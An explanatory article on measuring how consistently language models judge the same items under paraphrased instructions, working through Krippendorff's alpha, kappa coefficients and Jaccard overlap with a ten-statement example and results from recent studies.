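# Measuring whether language models give the same judgments across paraphrased prompts: Krippendorff's alpha and Jaccard overlap

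## What does it mean for a model to give the same judgment under different wordings?

A language model can follow plain-language instructions to classify a text, rate it or pick entries from a list. The same instruction can be worded in many ways, and the model's answer sometimes changes with the wording. *Paraphrase agreement* is the extent to which a model gives the same answers about the same material when the instructions are worded differently but mean the same thing. Two statistics are often used to measure it. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among a set of labels or ratings with the disagreement expected by chance. Jaccard overlap is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined.

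The question matters in practice because social scientists now use language models to label survey answers and news articles, and developers use them as *judges* to evaluate text, usually written by other models. If two research groups word the same task differently and get different labels, their results partly reflect their wording.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of 880 items for testing judges, pairs the instruction "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The same model answers both about the same statement. If it answers yes to one and no to the other, the difference comes from the wording or from the random variation that makes some models answer differently even when given the same prompt twice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues,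 2026) uses a looser pair, "Is the response understandable?" and a version that asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend".

### Items, wordings and runs

An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a statement, a summary or a pair of answers. A *wording* is one version of the instruction, which the researcher applies unchanged to every item. A *run* is one execution of a given wording on a given item by a given model. The answers from one model fit in a table with a column for each item and a row for each wording. Take an invented case in which a model judges ten statements under three wordings:

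| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wording B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wording C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Under all three wordings, the model answers yes to the same four statements and no to another three. Its answers are yes-yes-no on statements 8 and 9, and yes-no-no on statement 10.

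Each run of each model needs its own table. Bellibatlu and colleagues collect four answers per item, two under each of two wordings, so that they can compare the effect of changing the wording with that of repeating the same prompt. Each task has five wordings, but each item appears under only two of them, so many cells are empty by design. This allows a sound comparison within each item but not between wordings, because different pairs of wordings are tested on different items. The researchers therefore do not claim that any wording is more stable than another.

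Some studies reword the item and leave the instruction alone. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual questions and mathematics problems that call for a free-form answer. In a table of such data, each column would still hold the answers to one question, but the rows would have no shared meaning, because the second paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the second paraphrase of another. We can therefore check whether the answers within a column match, but not whether one wording is stricter than the rest, as we can in the table above, where the model answers yes seven times under wording A and only four times under wording C.

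### The analogy with human coders

Tables of this kind come from content analysis, in which several people, called coders, follow written instructions to sort the same texts into categories. Each row represents one coder. Inter-coder reliability is the agreement among different coders on the same texts, and intra-coder reliability is one coder's agreement with their own earlier work. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) applies both ideas to language models. Its Prompt Stability Score treats each wording, or each repeated run, as a "rater" and calculates Krippendorff's alpha across the raters.

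The analogy helps diagnose disagreement. Barrie and colleagues list four sources of it that human coding and machine labelling share: ambiguous instructions, messy or uninformative texts, a concept without a stable definition, and limited skill. They also point out that the analogy is imperfect. Researchers can sometimes establish that human coders are competent, then attribute any remaining disagreement to the instructions, the texts or the concept. A model's capability is harder to establish, so limited skill is harder to rule out as a cause of low agreement.

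A deeper mismatch is that a paraphrase study gives one model several wordings of the instructions, while a coding study normally gives several people the same wording. For a closer human comparison, Subasic and colleagues gave ten annotators the same reworded instructions that the models had received and collected annotations on 650 data points. The rate of identical judgments was 0.78, but this figure reflects differences between people as well as differences between wordings.

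Coders are also separate people, so when three of them independently choose the same label, their agreement is some evidence that the label reflects the text and not one person's habits. When one model answers three wordings, the same training shapes every answer, so matching answers are weaker evidence about the text. This matters when answers are combined by vote, as Subasic and colleagues do with five wordings. They acknowledge that their method assumes the five judgments are independent given the true label, an assumption that may fail because the same model produces all five.

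Finally, researchers choose the wordings they test rather than drawing them at random from a population. They write them, or generate them with a program and discard the unsuitable ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues call their five templates per task "a fixed set, not a sample", and limit their results to sensitivity to those rewordings. With the same model and items, a researcher who tries three nearly identical instructions will tend to find more agreement than one who tries three very different ones.

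### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

Paraphrase agreement is easy to confuse with agreement between models and agreement with people, partly because researchers often use the same coefficients for all three. To measure paraphrase agreement, researchers compare rows within one model's table. To measure agreement between models, they compare the same row in two models' tables. To measure agreement with people, they compare a model's rows with a row of human labels.

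These quantities can vary independently. Subasic and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, on identical tasks using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.82 on tasks with an objective answer and 0.25 on rating summaries. Neither value measures how much either model's judgments shift when the instruction changes.

On the Upheld data set, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 under the default wording and barely higher, at 0.44, under the best of the five wordings. But the five wordings often led to different judgments across the group of tasks that includes Upheld, in which a judge rates how much content two texts share. Agreement among the wordings averaged only 0.39 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

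The ten statements show how both results can hold at once. Suppose that statements 1 to 4 and statement 8 are true and the rest are false. The model is then wrong only about statement 9 under wording B and only about statement 8 under wording C. Each wording scores nine out of ten, so the scores don't show that two answers changed. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, answered 16.9% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. A majority vote across the paraphrases was also correct on 16.9%, but its result differed from the original one on 23% of the questions.

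### Stability and correctness

A model that gives the same answer under every wording may be wrong each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure stability as the share of items on which a judge makes the same decision under two wordings, so a judge that makes the same wrong decision on every item under both wordings gets a perfect score of 1.0. They intentionally leave accuracy out of this measure and report it separately.

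*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often consistent answers are wrong, although it tested reruns of the same prompt rather than rewordings. The task was to name the author of each of about 1,240 texts, five times per text. The answer was the same all five times for 404 texts, and it was correct for 310 of them. The other 94, nearly a quarter of the 404, got the same wrong answer every time.

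A model can also be stable by declining to answer. Faghih and colleagues graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B received the same grade under every paraphrase on about 95% of questions. It answered 0.4% of the original questions correctly and did not attempt 97%.

Instability does limit how often a model can be correct. If a statement is either true or false and two wordings mean the same thing, a yes and a no cannot both be right. Each of the three split columns in the ten-statement table must therefore contain at least one error. The model can be right under all three wordings on at most seven statements, and at most 27 of its 30 answers can be correct. This does not apply to tasks without a single right answer, such as rating how interesting a reply is. Where it does apply, accuracy can drop a lot when a model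 has to be right under every wording. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original form, but Faghih and colleagues found that it answered only 58.5% correctly under every wording.

### Categories, ratings and sets

The right statistic depends on the form of the answer.

| Form of answer | Example | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Category | yes or no; positive, negative or neutral | Krippendorff's alpha for nominal data; kappa |
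| Rating | coherence from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal or interval data |
| Set or list | the ten best entries out of a hundred | Jaccard overlap |

Categories without an order are *nominal* data, and any two different labels count as equally far apart. Ratings have an order, so a 4 differs less from a 5 than a 1 does. They are *ordinal* if only the order has meaning and *interval* if the distances do too. Alpha can handle all three types because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. Barrie and colleagues count all mismatches between categories equally, but use the squared difference for a ten-point scale of political ideology, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

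*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) shows why it matters how far apart two judgments are. The paper assigns work tasks to levels of exposure to automation, and it tested stability by applying three rewordings of the instruction to 1,000 tasks. The answers were within one level of each other on 99.8% of the tasks, but the exact level varied more with the wording. A measure that counts only exact matches would treat these one-level differences as complete disagreements.

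When a model's answer is a set of options, agreement needs a different measure, such as Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of options the two sets share by the number of distinct options across both. If a model selects P, Q and R under one wording and Q, R and S under another, the sets share two of four distinct options, so the overlap is 0.5. The same data can need more than one statistic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concerns automated interpretability, in which one language model writes explanations of the features inside another and a scoring procedure grades the explanations. The paper paraphrases the explanations, then compares the scores using an intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical ratings, and the lists of the top ten and top twenty features using Jaccard overlap. The correlation is useful to someone who needs the scores themselves, while someone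 who plans to inspect only the top ten features needs the overlap.

### Pairwise agreement and unanimity

Even for yes/no answers, there are two natural ways to count agreement. *Raw agreement* is the share of answer pairs that are identical, with no correction for chance. Three wordings form three pairs for each statement, so the ten-statement table has thirty pairs. The seven unanimous statements give 21 matching pairs, and the three split statements give one each, because two of their three answers match. Raw agreement is 24/30, or 0.80. Comparing the wordings two at a time gives the same result. Wordings A and B match on nine statements, A and C on seven, and B and C on eight, for an average of eight out of ten.

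*Unanimity* is the share of items on which all the wordings produce the same answer. Here it is 7/10. From the same table, one author could report 80% agreement and another could report that rewording changed the answer on 30% of the statements. With only two wordings, agreement and unanimity are equal, because each item has only one pair of answers to compare.

Unanimity and average pairwise agreement diverge as wordings are added. A new wording can split an item that was unanimous, but it cannot make a split item unanimous, so the share of unanimous items can only fall or stay the same. Average pairwise agreement can also rise, because the new pairs may match more or less often than the old ones. Suppose a fourth wording, D, produces the same answers as wording B except for a no on statement 1. It matches A on eight statements, B on nine and C on seven. The average over the six pairs is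 still 0.80, but only six of the ten statements are now unanimous.

If a model answers yes to an item under a share *p* of a large pool of acceptable wordings, two wordings drawn at random produce the same answer with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², regardless of how many wordings the researcher tries. The probability that *k* wordings all produce the same answer is *p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This shrinks toward 0 as *k* grows, unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1, meaning that the model gives the same answer under every wording in the pool. For an item with *p* = 0.9, expected pairwise agreement is 0.82 at any *k*, but the chance of unanimity is 0.73 with three wordings, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten.

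In published results, different measures of consistency give different figures for the same answers. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested moral dilemmas under five paraphrases. At least four of the five paraphrases agreed on 75.9% of the samples, two paraphrases matched 81% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues found that 21% of questions received more than one grade across their paraphrases, while two randomly drawn paraphrases had a 10% chance of receiving different grades.

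The formula behind that last figure understates disagreement between different wordings because it allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice, and a paraphrase always matches itself. For the original ten-statement table, the formula gives a disagreement of 0.13, while counting only pairs of different wordings gives 0.20. This difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows. The share of unanimous items still depends on the number of wordings, however, so a study with three wordings and a study with ten can report quite different shares for a model that is equally sensitive in both.

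## How can one tell that two prompts ask the same thing?

An agreement score measures a model's consistency only if the wordings ask for the same judgment. Suppose wording A in the ten-statement table asks whether a statement is accurate, and wording C asks whether it is accurate and free of misleading detail. The correct answer for a statement could then be yes under A and no under C. The model's changed answers to statements 8, 9 and 10 might all be correct, but they would still lower the agreement score.

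Two prompts are equivalent for a set of items if every item has the same correct answer under both. A researcher can test this by looking for an item whose correct answer differs between them. This is harder when the task has no single right answer, because the researcher then has to judge whether both prompts refer to the same quality and set the same standard for it.

### Rewordings that change the request

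| Change | Original | Reworded | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or sentence structure | Is this statement factually correct? | Is the following statement accurate? | Yes, if the synonyms match |
| Emphasis | Rate the reply for accuracy and depth | Rate the reply for clarity and usefulness | No |
| Added constraint | Is the reply interesting? | Is the reply captivating and interesting? | No, the second is stricter |
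| Negation or antonym | Is this statement correct? | Does this statement contain an error? | Same information, opposite answer |
| Leading phrase | Is this statement correct? | This statement is correct, isn't it? | Yes, but with pressure to say yes |

Supposed paraphrases can change a prompt's emphasis or add constraints. Subasic and colleagues print all their prompts, including five for rating the overall quality of a reply from 1 to 10. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Another wording lists accuracy and completeness, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A clear but inaccurate reply could reasonably get different scores under these instructions. The low agreement among the five (an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.28) therefore reflects both sensitivity to phrasing and a proper response to different criteria. In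 two groups of prompts for rating summaries, one wording in five also includes a reference summary, so the judge has different evidence.

Smaller additions are harder to classify. Subasic and colleagues suggest that "clear and easy to comprehend" may set a higher standard for a yes than "understandable" by implying that comprehension is not obvious. Whether to count such a pair as equivalent depends on the study's purpose. A researcher who wants to know how much a result depends on an arbitrary choice of phrase should include it, because another researcher might well have chosen the other phrase. But different answers to the two prompts are weaker evidence that the model contradicts itself, since the prompts may not ask the same thing.

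Changes to the answer scale need the same care. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026), which covers 1,235 survey questions, distinguishes between changes in a scale's wording, number of points, direction and order of options. A single agreement score across all four would not show which change affected the answers.

### Negation, antonyms and leading questions

Negation caused a serious error in an early version of the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues. One wording asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer no if the response was accurate, while the other wordings called for a yes. The scoring compared the raw answers, so a judge that answered both kinds of wording correctly counted as inconsistent.

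If one of five wordings reverses the meaning of yes and no, four of the ten possible pairs will match it with a wording that doesn't. If the items are spread evenly over the pairs, a judge that is always right will appear to change its decision on 40% of the items. In the actual benchmark, the defect inflated disagreement for every judge, and the apparent rate of changed decisions was nearly the same for all of them. This helped the researchers identify the cause, since a rate that does not vary with the model probably comes from the test. They withdrew the early version.

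When a paraphrase reverses a question, one remedy is to swap yes and no in its answers before comparing them. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead removed reversed wordings, reasoning that a negated question tests comprehension as well as stability. They note that this can only raise measured consistency, because reversed pairs are among the hardest.

Swapping yes and no also fails for some antonyms. If a statement must be either true or false, a yes to "Is it true?" matches a no to "Is it false?" But a mediocre summary is neither good nor bad, so a judge can correctly answer no to both "Is it good?" and "Is it bad?"

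In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested models on yes/no questions reworded with synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models became more likely to answer yes when the question sought agreement, and the models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Some of these tendencies already existed in models trained only to predict text, and later training did not fully remove them.

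Adding an agreement-seeking phrase to a question does not change the correct answer, so a model that shifts toward yes is inconsistent. However, it is inconsistent under social pressure, and few researchers would put such a phrase in an instruction for labelling text. Results for leading questions and antonyms should therefore be reported separately from results for neutral paraphrases.

### Ways of producing wordings

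Researchers can write the paraphrases by hand. This gives them control over the meaning, and a small set is easy to inspect. But they can also choose, perhaps unintentionally, paraphrases that make their method look stable. Barrie and colleagues give this as a reason to automate the paraphrasing.

PEGASUS, a separate paraphrasing model, rewords a starting prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. A temperature of *T* raises the ratio between two candidates' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a word that preserves the meaning is 100 times as likely as a word that changes it. At a temperature of 2 it is 10 times as likely, and at 5 about 2.5 times. At 0.1 the model practically never picks the worse word. A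 paraphrase involves many such choices, so at high temperatures its meaning tends to drift and it may stop making sense.

Barrie and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to generate ten wordings of a prompt at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. They kept the labeling model's temperature at 0.1 and did not change the part of the prompt that specifies the answer format. As the paraphrasing model's temperature rose, agreement generally fell and badly formatted answers became more common.

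A drop in agreement among close paraphrases is better evidence that the labelling procedure is fragile than a drop that comes only at high paraphrasing temperatures, when the prompts are visibly garbled and the instructions are poor. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat low temperatures as the main test and high ones as a stress test, and their practical guidance covers temperatures up to about 2. Averaging over the whole range would combine the two tests. Even at a low temperature, a paraphrase can lose an important qualifier, so someone has to read the prompts.

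A general-purpose language model can also write the variants. Subasic and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to produce four versions of each original prompt, which human annotators reviewed. Narrower instructions leave the model less room to add criteria. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for one specified kind of change at a time, such as replacing only prepositions. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) likewise used controlled changes to vocabulary and syntax, designed to keep the reworded text true in exactly the same circumstances as the original.

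### Similarity scores and human ratings

Subasic and colleagues report several checks on their prompts:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.93 on average |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.38 on average |
| Similarity ratings by three language models | 79%, 81% and 84% |
| Human ratings of whether two prompts require the same task | 76 out of 100 on average |

Subasic and colleagues argue that high embedding similarity combined with low word overlap indicates that two prompts express the same meaning in different words. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Word overlap here is the Jaccard overlap between the words of the two prompts, not between the model's answers.

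Word overlap alone can be a poor guide to whether two prompts ask the same thing. "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" ask essentially the same question but share only two of eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.25. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the first question reverses the answer, yet the old and new versions share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67.

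Embeddings are better at recognising synonyms, but a high similarity score does not guarantee that two prompts ask the same thing either. The average score of 0.93 covers all the prompt pairs, including those with different quality criteria. Long prompts often share a topic, a layout and a rating scale, so changing one criterion may barely affect the score.

The human ratings measure more directly whether two prompts ask for the same thing. Three annotators each rated whether the two prompts in every pair required the same evaluation task. The figure of 76 is a percentage of the possible range, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it would correspond to an average of about 4. That average could come from many pairs that differ slightly or a few that differ a lot, and readers would need the rating of each pair to tell which.

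The annotators also agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. Subasic and colleagues cite the kappa as evidence that the prompts are equivalent, but it measures only how consistent the ratings are. Kappa would also be high if the annotators all recognised that certain prompts ask for different things.

### Does prompt similarity predict agreement?

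Subasic and colleagues found almost no relationship between a prompt set's average embedding similarity and its agreement (correlation −0.11, *p* = 0.157). Similarity accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement. If differences in meaning caused most of the disagreement, more similar prompts should produce more similar judgments. The researchers conclude that judges respond to superficial features of the wording.

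The narrow range of similarity scores weakens this conclusion. Similarity varied only from 0.92 to 0.95, while agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 on kappa, so a relationship that is strong over a wider range might not show up here. Embeddings may also miss the differences that matter, such as a new criterion. Still, the result establishes that among prompts that all score above 0.9, the similarity score does little to predict which will agree.

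The temperature experiment by Barrie and colleagues covers a much wider range of prompts, from close rewordings to garbled instructions, and agreement does generally fall as those prompts move away from the original. The two results are compatible. A similarity score may help to discard bad paraphrases, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase asks the same thing as the original.

### How well people agree about paraphrases

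Human review is less reliable for some kinds of change than for others. Chataigner and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 4,452 generated paraphrases of short passages from a test of social bias, and a third settled disagreements. A valid paraphrase had to make only the requested change, preserve the meaning and sound natural. The researchers also built an automatic filter that required, among other things, an embedding similarity of at least 0.75.

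| Type of change | Annotators' kappa, GPT-4o paraphrases | Annotators' kappa, DeepSeek paraphrases | Share of filter-approved paraphrases that people judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 0.79 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Prepositions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 89% |
| African American English | 0.45 | 0.59 | 83% |
| Active or passive voice | 0.51 | 0.33 | 43% |
| Synonyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 67% |

Annotators agreed least about synonym replacement, perhaps the most familiar kind of paraphrase. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, and two of the three annotators were not native English speakers. The kappas measure agreement on all three requirements together, not on meaning alone, and they apply to passages rather than instructions. Still, they are a reason to use several reviewers and to ask about meaning and style separately.

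Changing the voice was also hard for the generating models, and only about 33% of GPT-4o's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. When the filter found no valid paraphrase, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. This preserves the meaning, but in a study of paraphrase agreement it would mean comparing the model's answers to identical prompts, which could make the model look more stable than it is.

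### What a structural audit can check

After withdrawing their early version, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote a program that checks four properties of the released prompts. Both wordings in a pair must ask for the same set of answers, and neither may reverse the meaning of an answer. Each must use the vocabulary of its own task, so that a coherence question stays about coherence. The two wordings must also differ enough that the test isn't trivial. All twenty wordings in the current version pass.

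The program would catch the reversed question, but it cannot establish that two instructions ask for the same judgment. It relies on the researchers' list of expressions that count as the same concept. If a judge applies a stricter standard to "factually correct" than to "accurate", the program will not detect it. Paired wordings also differ by up to 3.7 school grades in reading difficulty, and some put the query much earlier than others. Either difference could make one version harder without changing what it asks.

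Small differences in format can matter too. Two of the wordings for comparing passages do not require a one-letter answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these passages, 33% of its answers on one side of the comparison were unusable, compared with 12% on the other. Unusable answers count as disagreement, so Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat this result as evidence of sensitivity to wording.

No independent person or model rated whether the current pairs are equivalent. The researchers ran a model-based check that approved every pair, but they rejected it as circular because it consulted the program that generated the prompts. Readers can inspect the pairs themselves, since only the instructions differ within a pair and the whole benchmark uses just forty pairs of instructions.

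### What a study should publish

Readers can judge equivalence for themselves if a study publishes:

- every wording in full, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the request), the answer format and the place where the item appears;
- the method that produced the wordings, with the model and temperature if a program wrote them, and a record of edits and discarded versions;
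- the equivalence rating of each pair, the exact question put to the raters and their agreement with each other;
- the rules for reversed labels, unusable answers and paraphrases identical to the original;
- the model's answer to each item under each wording.

A reader who has the individual answers can remove a wording they doubt and recalculate the agreement. For example, dropping wording C from the ten-statement table raises raw agreement from 0.80 to 0.90.

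## How is Krippendorff's alpha calculated, and why can it be low when agreement is high?

Raw agreement is hard to interpret by itself because some answers match by chance. A model that ignored the statements and answered yes or no by tossing a fair coin would still give the same answer under two wordings half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, allows for this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

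α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of answer pairs within the same item that differ. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if the answers had nothing to do with the items. Alpha is 1 when answers to the same item never differ, 0 when they differ as often as expected by chance, and 0.5 when they differ half that often.

### Observed disagreement

The ten-statement table, with its seven unanimous statements and three split ones, contains 17 yes answers and 13 no answers.

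Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds the calculation on a coincidence table, which counts how often each answer occurs alongside each other answer to the same item. For nominal data, where every mismatch counts equally, the steps are:

1. Keep only the pairable answers, meaning answers to items that have at least one other answer. All 30 qualify here.
2. List the pairs of answers within each item, in both orders. An item with *m* answers has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so each statement has six.
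3. Give each pair a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), which is 1/2 here.
4. Add up the weighted pairs for each combination of answers.

The weight makes an item's pairs add up to *m*, so each answer counts once. Without it, an item with five answers would contribute 20 pairs and an item with two answers only 2.

A statement with three yeses adds 6 × 1/2 = 3 to the yes-yes cell. Statement 8 has two yes-yes pairs, two yes-no pairs and two no-yes pairs, so it adds 1 to each of those cells. The whole table gives:

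| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| **No** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 17 | 13 | 30 |

The yes-no and no-yes cells hold the mismatches, so Dₒ = (3 + 3)/30 = 0.20. This equals 1 minus the raw agreement of 0.80, which is always true for nominal data when every item has the same number of answers.

### Expected disagreement

To find Dₑ, imagine writing all 30 answers on slips of paper, mixing them in a bag and drawing two. The chance of a yes followed by a no is 17/30 × 13/29, and the chance of a no followed by a yes is the same. Together they give

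Dₑ = (2 × 17 × 13)/(30 × 29) = 442/870 = 0.508

and α = 1 − 0.20/0.508 = 0.61. The model's answers to the same statement differ about 39% as often as answers drawn at random from the bag.

The denominator is *n*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of pairable answers, because nobody can draw the same slip twice. With more than two categories, Dₑ is the probability that two slips carry different labels. "Chance" here means that answers are assigned to items at random while the overall frequency of each answer stays the same, not that the model guesses.

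In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six of them. They use one category 14 times and the other 6 times, so two answers drawn at random from these 20 would differ 44% of the time. The observers' answers to the same item differ 40% of the time, which is only slightly less, so alpha is just 0.095.

### Negative values

Alpha is negative when answers to the same item differ more often than chance predicts. Krippendorff gives two causes, systematic disagreement and sampling error.

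A reversed question produces systematic disagreement. Suppose a model is asked whether each of ten statements is true, then whether each is false, and always answers correctly. Every statement gets one yes and one no, so Dₒ is 1. With ten answers of each kind, Dₑ is 200/380, or 0.526, and alpha is −0.90. A strongly negative alpha is therefore a good reason to look for a reversed label.

This warning becomes less reliable as the number of wordings grows. With three wordings and two possible answers, at least two answers to every item must match, and alpha cannot fall below −0.5. If only one wording in a large set is reversed, the others agree with each other and alpha may well stay positive.

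An alpha slightly below 0 is usually unremarkable, because alpha varies around 0 from sample to sample when the answers are unrelated to the items.

### Missing and malformed answers

Alpha can be calculated even when some answers are missing. In Krippendorff's example, four observers judge twelve items, and seven of the 48 possible answers are missing, which leaves 41. One item has only one answer, which cannot form a pair, so the calculation drops it and uses the other 40.

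This is harmless when the gaps are unrelated to the answers, as with the planned gaps in the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Refusals and malformed answers are different, because a model may be more likely to refuse when an item is difficult or its wording is unclear, and its answers are also likely to differ in those cases.

Suppose that under wording C the model refuses to judge statements 8, 9 and 10, the three on which its answers were split. Treating the refusals as missing leaves 27 answers, 17 yes and 10 no. Statements 8 and 9 now have two yeses each, and only statement 10 is still split. Dₒ falls to 2/27 = 0.074, Dₑ is 0.484, and alpha rises from 0.61 to 0.85. The model appears more consistent because its refusals removed most of the disagreement from the data.

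A researcher could instead count "refused" as a third category. Each of the three statements then contains a mismatch between an answer and a refusal, and alpha is 0.60. This is the better choice when refusals themselves matter, such as when a model screens posts and someone has to handle the ones it won't label.

But counting refusals as a category can also make a model look more consistent than it is, because refusals under every wording count as perfect agreement. Malformed answers are also hard to classify, because a clear yes may be marked as malformed only for a missing full stop or an extra sentence. A study should therefore report how many answers were unusable under each wording, and calculate alpha both with and without them.

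### Do wordings qualify as raters?

A researcher can calculate alpha for any table of answers, but its usual interpretation depends on how the answers were collected. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) lists several conditions. The items should be independent of each other and approximate a random sample of the material being studied. Observers should work independently, follow the same instructions, and be "common enough to be found elsewhere".

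Krippendorff's alpha requires coders to work from the same instructions, which a paraphrase study deliberately varies. In such a study, alpha measures how well judgments agree across the particular wordings used, and it also reflects any random variation between runs.

Sending each prompt in a separate conversation prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but the answers still share one model's training. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that choosing coders who are close acquaintances can inflate agreement, so that it no longer shows whether other coders could reproduce the data. Testing one model with several wordings is a more extreme case, because the same model fills the role of every coder.

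Krippendorff also regards a single coder's consistency with themselves, which he calls stability, as weaker evidence of reliability than agreement among different coders. Paraphrase agreement is closer to stability because the same model makes every judgment. A high alpha across wordings therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the same alpha across independent people. It indicates that, for this model and items like these, it matters little which of these wordings is used.

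The calculation also treats raters as interchangeable. The coincidence table does not record which wording produced which answer, so alpha cannot show that one wording is stricter than the others. In the ten-statement table, the model answers yes seven times under wording A, six times under B and four times under C. If B and C exchanged their answers to statement 8, the counts would be seven, five and five, but alpha would still be 0.61. The share of each answer under each wording is easy to report and would show such differences.

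### Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa and Cohen's kappa

Several related coefficients have the same form as alpha and differ in how they estimate chance.

| Coefficient | Raters | Source of the expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Two | Pooled answers, with each slip returned to the bag |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, the same number for each item | Pooled answers, with each slip returned to the bag |
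| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater's own answer frequencies |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Pooled answers, without returning slips |

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. Its expected disagreement is slightly lower than alpha's because the first slip goes back into the bag, so the same answer can be drawn twice. For the ten statements, the expected disagreement is 442/900 = 0.491 instead of 0.508, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.59, compared with an alpha of 0.61. In general, alpha exceeds Fleiss's kappa by (1 − kappa)/*n*. With 3,000 answers in the same proportions, the difference would be about 0.0001, so in most studies the choice between them hardly matters if the data are nominal and complete.

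The choice between alpha and Cohen's kappa can matter more. Wordings A and C match on seven of ten statements, with 70% yes answers under A and 40% under C. Cohen's kappa uses these two frequencies to calculate chance agreement. Independent answers would match 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of the time, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.44. Scott's pi uses the pooled share of 55% yes, which gives a chance agreement of 50.5% and a pi of 0.39. Alpha is 0.42 with so few answers and would approach 0.39 in a larger sample with the same proportions.

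Cohen's kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is based on each wording's own strictness, and that estimate is lower when one wording is lenient and the other strict. Hayes and Krippendorff object that systematic disagreement can therefore increase kappa. This matters especially for paraphrase agreement, where a difference in strictness between two wordings is part of what the researcher wants to detect.

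The same effect appears in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which compared 21 judges with human or reference labels. For most judges, kappa and alpha were nearly the same. Qwen 3 8B had one of the larger differences, with a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257 on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. It also had the study's strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which is likely to make a judge use the labels in different proportions from the reference.

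### The effect of skewed answers

Now keep the three split statements exactly as they were, but suppose that the other seven all get three yeses. The model still contradicts itself on the same three statements, and raw agreement is still 0.80. The pooled answers, however, are now 26 yes and 4 no. Two answers drawn from the bag would usually both be yes, so

Dₑ = (2 × 26 × 4)/(30 × 29) = 208/870 = 0.239

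and α = 1 − 0.20/0.239 = 0.16. Alpha has dropped from 0.61 to 0.16 although no additional answer disagrees with another.

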